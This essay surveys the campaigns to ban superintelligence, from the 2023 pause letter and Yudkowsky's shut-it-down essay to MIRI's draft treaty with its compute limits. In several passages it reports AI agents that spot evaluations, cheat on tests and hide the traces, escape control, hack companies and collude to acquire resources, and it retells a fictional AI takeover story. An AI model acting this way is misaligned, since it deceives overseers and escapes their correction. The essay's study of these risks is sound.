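# Calls to ban superintelligence and shut down frontier AI development, and whether they leave room for compromise

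## What is being demanded, and what makes a demand absolute

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for a halt to the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Some want governments to forbid superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. Others want companies to stop training AI systems stronger than the ones they already have, for months, for decades or permanently. Advocates disagree about what to prohibit and whether the prohibition should ever end. The terms they use obscure a fair amount of this disagreement.

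### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data, but definitions vary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues count a system as AGI if it equals or beats human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100% using test batteries designed for people.

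Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems that researchers scored in a 2025 study fail the well-educated-adult test, because it requires parity across the whole range of human abilities and those systems did badly at some basic ones, such as storing long-term memories. A law banning AGI under this definition would still allow a system with poor long-term memory, even if it were very good at designing its successors.

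Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but "greatly" is too vague for a legal definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can safely test for that, so under the draft anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The drafters also want the halt to come before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might speed up the path to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence can therefore also forbid much AI development that falls short of it.

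Frontier development means training AI systems more capable than the best that exist. To train a model, a developer uses a computer to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, repeatedly on data until the model performs well. A training run is one such computation. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which regulators monitor or forbid a training run.

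The frontier can be defined by how much computation a model's training used or by what the model can do. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 classes a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The MIRI draft would forbid new training runs at a hundredth of that. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

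Numerical limits are easier to check, but they become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and would fall below a limit that once covered it. A definition based on capability avoids this problem but is hard to apply in advance. A rule against training dangerous systems has to apply before training begins, and Bengio and colleagues note that even developers often find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do.

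A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. A ban, or prohibition, is a rule that forbids an activity, either permanently or until stated conditions, called exit conditions, are met. Writers use "moratorium" for both pauses and bans. An interim step is a weaker measure that supporters of the full demand would back on the way to it. Alignment, which comes up in nearly every argument about when a halt could end, means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

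### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The demand for a halt first reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, earlier that month, and the letter called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

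The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. By the end of March the list had over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors on it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter had leaked before its embargo ended, and someone had maliciously added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

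Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute on the letter's first anniversary, conceded that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". He could point to a good deal of government activity in the same twelve months: an executive order from President Biden that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of that the letter caused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) more modestly credited the letter with helping to make it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

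Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who were worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the subject, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, reported on a debate about pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. Many of them had signed the letter, yet the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. In his view, the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for some other, similar position.

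The objections Alexander collected are fairly practical. Most people in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might stop nothing. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, and developers would rush to use six months of better hardware when it ended. This problem is usually called compute overhang. A sudden jump in capability seems more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, which give researchers a chance to find and fix problems. The firms that care most about safety would also be the most likely to honour a pause, so they would lose ground to the rest. Alexander granted that a pause would have one real benefit, which was more time for alignment research and political preparation.

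Zvi Mowshowitz had a different complaint in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He had declined to sign the letter but was at first glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong because, he wrote, opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as though they must all have wanted that particular pause.

On 30 May 2023 a second organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the systems. The Center wanted to make it common knowledge that serious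 people held this view, because many found it awkward to raise. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* which, unlike the 2023 statement, demands a prohibition.

### Three senses of "absolute"

Critics often call these demands absolute, and so do some of the people who make them. The word can mean at least three things.

Calling a demand for a ban absolute can mean that the ban has no exit condition, so nothing anyone might discover, build or prove would make the forbidden activity acceptable. It can also mean that no benefit or payment would justify an exception, including promised cures, profits or compensation. Or it can mean that whoever makes the demand rejects every weaker measure, even as an interim step that would reduce the danger somewhat.

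An invented case shows how these can occur separately. Villagers living below an old dam demand that the company running it keep the reservoir half empty until independent engineers certify the wall. The company offers every household a large sum to let it fill the reservoir this year. They refuse, and would refuse ten times as much. The company then offers to install a flood siren unconditionally. They accept the siren but still demand that the reservoir stay half empty until the wall is certified.

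The villagers are absolute about payment, since no amount of money would make them accept the risk. They are not absolute about the ban's end, since a certificate would end it, or about interim steps, since they accepted the siren. One of their neighbours would accept the risk for enough money, but he wants the reservoir kept half empty for ever because he doesn't believe any engineer will ever be able to vouch for the wall.

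The certificate and the money might each get the reservoir filled, but the certificate is evidence that the danger has gone, while the money pays people to live with it. Someone who would lift a ban on superintelligence once scientists had shown it to be safe has not agreed to accept the danger in return for something else. If the company had offered the siren only on condition that the villagers drop their demand, the siren would have been another form of payment, and they would presumably have turned it down. A campaigner can likewise support compulsory safety tests for AI models and still refuse to drop their own demand in return for them.

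A halt may also last for more or less time than the demand for it specifies. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. The same could happen to a pause with a good exit condition. Conversely, most participants thought that any halt would have to be temporary, whatever its advocates wanted, because training methods and chips keep improving and it may at some point be possible to train a dangerous system on a laptop. Whether a demand is "absolute" in the first sense is therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would last.

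### Four questions to put to any demand

The demands differ mostly in what they forbid, on what grounds, when the ban may end, and what is acceptable in the meantime. The 2023 pause letter is a convenient test case, partly because it covers these four points so unevenly.

The proposed pause was narrow. Companies could go on selling their existing systems, and most research could continue. But "more powerful than GPT-4" had no settled meaning. The Future of Life Institute answered that the computation used in a training run was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Nora Belrose, who argued in the same 2023 debate that a pause would backfire, expected labs to exploit any such definition, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

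The reasons for a ban limit what could lift it. The Future of Life Institute gave several in its open letter. It warned that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Better science could answer that objection. But the institute also asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, and insisted that unelected technology executives must not make such decisions for everyone. Proof that the systems were controllable would not address the concerns of someone who signed for those reasons.

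The letter is weak on when the ban may end. It sets a minimum of six months and gives the labs a task for that time, but does not specify what should happen if they have not finished. The proposals in *Pause For Thought* show other ways a halt could end. Under what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and stay stopped for almost as long as their lead over rivals allows. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause lasts slightly under two years. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency able to inspect new models. A total stop is for people who expect advanced AI to deceive any inspector, or to be too dangerous even to test, so a working agency would not resolve their concerns.

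Alongside the pause, the letter calls for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Aguirre strongly supported such interim steps. A year later, with no pause in sight, he was still asking for most of them, and he thought the regulation that governments had already passed deserved praise.

The extinction statement answers only one of the four questions. It gives a reason, the risk of extinction, but forbids nothing, which is probably why the heads of three leading AI companies could sign it and keep training models.

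## Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut it all down

On 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had by then spent about twenty years trying to persuade the AI industry that its work could kill everyone. He had refused to sign the letter, and in the essay he set out the measures he thought would be enough.

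### The measures

Yudkowsky's central demand is a moratorium on new large training runs that covers the whole world and has no end date. To make it work, he wants governments to:

- shut down all the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that developers use to train AI models) and all the large training runs
- cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years
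- make no exceptions for governments or militaries
- sign international agreements immediately, so that the forbidden work can't move abroad
- track every GPU sold
- be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air

The cap has to fall because training methods keep getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters cite, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1/240 of its original value within five years to keep developers from reaching a given level of capability. Yudkowsky doesn't give a starting figure or define "large", but MIRI's draft agreement later supplied numbers.

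Yudkowsky rules out a military exception partly because of how other countries would see it. He writes that if the United States moves first, China needs to see that the Americans are trying to prevent a disaster, not seeking an advantage. He also thinks no one can truly own a superintelligence, so one built by a military would be as deadly as one built by a company.

Yudkowsky's proposed ban is indefinite, but it could end. He says that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough precision, preparation and new scientific insight, whereas StopAI's founders want a permanent ban because they think control is impossible. Yudkowsky would accept expert certification that a system was safe, but he thinks no expert is anywhere near able to provide it. He notes that AI took more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level, and guesses that making superhuman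 AI safe could take at least half as long. That implies a halt of thirty years or more, but he doesn't say what would count as success or who would judge it.

The essay also gives a second reason to stop. Yudkowsky says that because nobody can read what goes on inside AI systems, developers may at some point unknowingly create conscious minds that ought to have rights. He separates this from the danger of extinction, which he says does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A method for controlling superintelligence would not settle the concern about conscious minds.

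### Whether current methods lead to superintelligence

Yudkowsky's main argument is that developers can reach superintelligence by carrying on roughly as they are, that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that the first serious failure would leave no one alive to correct it. If all three claims are true, everyone dies. He covers this in a few paragraphs of the essay, and he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue it at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

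The essay offers little support for the first step. Yudkowsky points to the pace of progress and says that nobody can calculate the critical level of capability in advance, so a laboratory might pass it without noticing. The book offers more. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some AI executives openly plan to build superintelligence and would profit enormously from it. They also expect AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up, and they argue that no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than brains.

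The point about physics establishes little, since physics permitted aeroplanes for thousands of years before anyone flew one. A sceptic can accept that machines may one day outthink people and still expect today's methods to level off well short of that. If the sceptic is right, a ban on large training runs would sacrifice real benefits to prevent something those runs can't produce. Yudkowsky's record of predictions doesn't help his case either. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010.

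Yudkowsky replies that his case doesn't depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he compares AI development to crossing a minefield, and wants a conservative limit because nobody knows how many more steps are safe. He also argues that a plateau might not last. Even if language models never become superintelligent themselves, they might get good enough at half-blindly adjusting AI designs to produce a smarter system, which could then produce a smarter one again.

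Events since 2023 have mostly supported Yudkowsky on this step. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites the coding agents of 2025, which could automate programming tasks that take hours, and Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026 whose hacking ability it compares to a nation state's. These examples don't prove that the same methods will produce a system better than people at everything, but anyone who expects the methods to level off must now expect that to happen at a considerably higher level of ability than they would have in 2023.

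### Whether anyone can make it care about people

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, not to hate them. He thinks indifference would be enough for it to kill them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He writes that developers might in principle build in some concern for human beings, but they don't currently know how.

The book's explanation is that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. The behaviour comes from the weights that training produces, and nobody can look at 500 billion of them and tell what they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who can make a baby without much idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

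They then argue that training a system to succeed tends to give it goals, in the limited sense that a chess program "wants" to win. The program defends its queen because doing so reliably helps it win, and it needs no feelings to do this.

The third part of the explanation is that the goals may not be the ones the trainers intended. Natural selection favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Sweet and fatty foods were good for our ancestors, so craving them did no harm until supermarkets made them easy to get. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful and honest might pick up a strange aim that happens to produce helpful behaviour during training but leads to different behaviour once its circumstances change.

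Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide, because no engineer could pause natural selection, look at the results, add test cases and make changes. AI companies can do all of that, and they also have laws to obey and useful products to sell. He thinks a better reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research.

By 2023, OpenAI had proposed using AI to help solve the alignment problem, and Yudkowsky wrote that merely hearing this plan should make any sensible person panic. He and Soares respond more fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They concede that AI might help researchers see inside models, but argue that seeing a fault doesn't fix it. They also argue that a system able to find the solution by itself would already be too capable to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are correct.

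Kraus calls the last of these claims rather bold, and finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with. The disagreement is over whether AI development will include such a stage and how long it would last. It also matters whether people could understand what the AI told them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, regard the plan of having AI solve AI safety as questionable unless the people making the decisions end up with enough understanding of their own. That seems right, because if a model produces a long argument that its successor is safe, somebody has to be able to find any mistakes in it.

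Recent evidence supports a moderate version of Yudkowsky's premise. He reports in 2026 that the latest models usually recognise when someone is testing them and may try to hide misconduct, for instance by writing code that cheats on a test and then removing the traces. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI did not want any of this, so its training had failed to give the agents the goals it intended. But these failures of present methods don't show whether researchers will find better ones in time.

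### Whether the first failure would be the last

Engineers normally learn from accidents. When a bridge falls down, they find out why and build the next one differently. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would allow no second attempt, because the people who got it wrong would be dead. This is true only if the AI would win a conflict with humanity and earlier, smaller failures could not teach people enough to prevent the disaster.

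On the first point, he compares humanity's chances to those of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He imagines an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people, and says it wouldn't need a body because some laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story over three chapters of the book about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence.

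Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen every obstacle that Sable gets past. AI companies could protect their models from theft, biological laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. Even a brilliant scientist may need many slow experiments to invent a weapon. By the time a superintelligence appears, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might resist a takeover.

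Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on their side, so the agents might well collude and leave humanity out. This reply depends on the previous premise, that alignment is very difficult. If alignment works tolerably well most of the time, the other agents might offer quite a lot of protection, and the superintelligence would have a much harder fight. Someone who doubts that alignment is so difficult should therefore be less sure that a rogue system would win.

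On the second point, the book compares alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. A probe's defects may show up only after launch, when no one can repair it. A nuclear reaction can run out of control faster than the operators can respond. A computer's defences have to hold against an intelligent attacker looking for a case nobody thought of. Superintelligence would combine these difficulties, and the attacker might be the system itself. The book also argues that any AI weak enough to test safely is working under different conditions from one that could kill everyone.

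Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares may have in mind something like the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which came with brains only a few times larger. If AI improves more smoothly than that, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe, and learn from survivable mistakes. He also finds the world of the Sable story implausibly complacent. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, no government has meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers.

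The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. AI agents escaped and attacked companies but nobody died, so at least one serious warning came before any fatal failure, more or less as Kraus had expected. But warnings only help if somebody passes them on and developers change what they do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien point out that OpenAI was not even fairly open about the matter until the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than its first announcements implied.

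### How sure one has to be

In the essay, Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen". He later told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature, and it seems hard to justify. Someone who gives each of the three premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion about a 51% chance, or 12.5% if each premise gets 50%.

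Those numbers are still horrifying. Kraus thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high, so a reader can reject Yudkowsky's certainty and still support a ban. Other parts of Yudkowsky's programme depend more on how likely extinction is. A 12.5% chance might persuade a government to stop its own companies, but threatening a nuclear power requires a stronger justification.

The book reached a wide audience. Its authors call it an instant bestseller, with praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in the chamber in January 2026. Shortly before publication, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist, and that someone eventually has to say what is happening. Shariatmadari thought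 the authors did not represent the scientific consensus, but he made the fair point that somebody can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom and still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve them.

Much of this comes from a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Kraus wants the authors to show that disaster would follow, and finds that they haven't, while Yudkowsky wants developers to show that it wouldn't. He writes that if governments held AI to the standards they apply to a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, they would close the whole field tomorrow.

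Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a system well enough to deploy it. They chose it because the uncertainty and the stakes are both so high. They say engineers can support a safety claim with direct measurements when there is little uncertainty, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when there is a great deal. Nobody can measure a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so neither side can meet the ordinary standard of proof, and much depends on which side has the burden of proof. Barrett and colleagues also remark that being unable to understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful to know. If developers can't explain why a system is safe, that is relevant to whether they should build it.

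### Airstrikes and the risk of nuclear war

The essay's most notorious passage concerns countries outside the agreement. If intelligence indicates that one of them is building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky writes, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wants diplomats to state openly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity matters more than avoiding all-out nuclear war, and that allies with nuclear weapons would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

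Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to drop nuclear bombs on data centres. Futurism summed up his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. On 31 March, two days after publication, he explained that he meant a pre-emptive strike on a data centre, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He would accept the risk of that country's nuclear retaliation, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His original wording supports this explanation, since he had written of running a risk of nuclear exchange and had not proposed starting one.

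Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered on 30 March that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about this so that people could debate whether the treaty's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. He distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force by individuals, which he did not endorse.

The accusation returned in April 2026, after a 20-year-old allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the mainstream AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the attack, though some people online cheered it. Yudkowsky responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

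His main argument there against private violence is that it couldn't work. If Altman or any other executive disappeared, someone else would take over, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In his view, preventing that requires a rule that holds everywhere, which only states can enforce. He also says that violent movements lose public sympathy and tend to fail. One reader replied beneath the essay that governments can be capricious too, and that Yudkowsky had not really shown why predictable punishment must come from a state.

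Defenders of the essay often describe the airstrike as ordinary treaty enforcement. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate he hosted in April 2026, Liron Shapira presented it as a last resort against a country that violates a treaty. His opponent, the engineer John Alioto, said he was misstating Yudkowsky's position. Alioto is right on this point, because the essay's example is a country that never joined the agreement and so could not have violated it.

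In the addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky grants that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that a threat against the rest would be extraordinary. The closest precedent he offers is Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that no treaty had authorised that strike, that it was unlawful under international law, and that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without signing an agreement to bomb countries that had reactors. The force Yudkowsky has in mind would come from states acting openly under a policy they had announced in advance, but it would be hard to call that force "lawful" if the target had never signed the treaty.

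A threat of this kind might also cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence would kill everyone, and thinks its power or survival depends on having the best AI, could see the threat as aggression. It might hide its data centres, put air defences around them, or strike first. Intelligence agencies can be wrong about what is in a building. An alliance that has promised to bomb data centres will also find it hard to back down if the other side defies the threat.

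Yudkowsky answers that silence would be worse. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large GPU cluster could annihilate their populations, and Russia started to build one, they would want to destroy it whatever Russia threatened, even if their belief were false. He argues that it would be much safer for Russia to know this beforehand. He blames unclear warnings for several wars, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and, on one historical view, Hitler's attack on Poland. In 2026 he gave the example of North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, building an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips. He said diplomats should tell its leaders that they are terrifying the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless they close it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would fare badly if it did.

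This is a good argument for stating a threat clearly once the great powers have decided to act on it, but a much weaker one for making the threat at all. In both of his examples, China and the United States already agree and face a single holdout. If either were the holdout, the same policy would have one superpower threatening to bomb the other's most valued industry, and stating the threat clearly wouldn't make it safe. MIRI seems to share some of this concern. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by members of its staff, considers a world where countries slow each other's AI projects through sabotage and deterrence, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe there is unacceptable. Airstrikes make sense in Yudkowsky's scheme only as a last resort for enforcing a halt that the leading countries have already accepted.

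Opponents also say that enforcing a worldwide ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about nuclear weapons, and that governments then slowed their spread without a dictatorship. He says a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre would add very little to the list of things nearly everyone mustn't do. That is true at the start, but it would become less true as the cap fell and the rule began to cover cheaper and more ordinary computers.

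Yudkowsky never expected governments to adopt any of this. He wrote in the addendum that he expected everyone to die and that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted this one would ever be available.

### Where Yudkowsky gives ground

Yudkowsky opens the essay by conceding that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", and he says he respects the people who signed the letter. He later says he would back a six-month moratorium if there were a plan for survival that needed only that, but that no such plan exists. He had a reason for not campaigning for the weaker measure anyway. Friends had told him that people hearing about the danger for the first time tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then", and he thought anyone that sensible deserved to hear how bad things were and shouldn't come away thinking six months would fix it.

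By 2025 he sounded harsher, telling the New York Times that anything short of a shutdown was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder took this to mean that he left no middle ground and saw work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour as meaningless. The remark is a little milder than that. He was saying that weaker measures wouldn't save anyone, and he could believe that and still prefer them to nothing. Still, a politician who offered him such a measure could expect very little in return, and certainly not that he would stop calling for a shutdown.

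Yudkowsky's other concession in 2023 was that, with complete freedom to write the laws, he might allow a single exception for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these systems on text from the internet, or to the point where the systems start talking or planning. He would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters even slightly, so it is hardly a negotiating position. But it shows that he fears general systems that can understand people and make plans more than he fears a narrow tool for designing drugs.

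Yudkowsky's 2023 essay called for shutting down every large GPU cluster. In 2026 he described a somewhat softer regime in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where governments would gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Some existing AI systems could still run, though he still wants a law against making them much more capable.

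In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes his response to a half-measure. Some politicians asked for his opinion of a national ban on new data centres until the country had sensible regulations. He neither endorsed the ban nor told them to give up, but replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later widened the proposal by adding a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was amazed and a little humbled that his words might have had an effect.

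*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a more deliberate interim step. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every future it examines except "Off Switch and Halt", and it asks governments to start by building the ability to halt dangerous AI work and preparing for international agreements. A government could do both without first accepting that everyone will die unless AI development stops.

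## MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a draft agreement with the numerical limits that Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had left out. They call these numbers best guesses. They don't expect governments to sign the agreement soon, because neither the United States nor China is worried enough yet, but they hope it can serve as an end goal for AI policy.

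Their argument needs less certainty than Yudkowsky's. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues think that is enough to justify a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty built around a compute cap in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but they left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. MIRI's draft describes the enforcement body in detail and adds a ban on some research. A second version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but gives other countries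 much more say.

### The limits on training

The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and hand over the training code. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
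- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Anyone who trains an existing model further may use at most 10^23 FLOP, and needs approval above 10^22.

The last rule is there because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they may be able to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

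The top limit was already below the frontier when MIRI proposed it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit. Under the draft, OpenAI could keep running GPT-4 but couldn't retrain it from scratch.

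The agreement's technical body could authorise runs above the limit for self-driving cars, medical technology, safety tests and other work it considers safe, although the United States and China could each veto its decision. These exceptions are much broader than the single one for biology that Yudkowsky tentatively suggested in 2023.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is so uncertain and changing so fast that thresholds are likely to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler are more favorable in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they recommend thresholds as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, and warn against using them alone to decide what to do about a model.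 MIRI's draft does more or less what they warn against, because it bans training runs at a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, whatever the resulting model would be like.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before training. They chose a low limit because one that was too high could be disastrous, so they would accept a rule that catches some harmless models. A dangerous model might still be small enough to get through, so the technical body could test models from the middle band, order a pause if it saw something worrying, and lower the limits.

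### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can enforce the limits only if they know where the chips are. AI chips are expensive, specialised and made in very few places. In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all of the chips' main processors. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

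The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take them forty years. In his talk, Scher had set the limit at eight chips, which suggests these numbers are provisional.

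Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could generally stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Owners could run existing AI models and do other permitted work, but they would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not reliably check.

The draft's appendix on chips sets deadlines for finding existing clusters. They roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to complete a training run at the 10^24 limit:

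| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The main text gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters and move them into declared facilities. This deadline also covers small clusters, for which the projected time in the appendix is two years.

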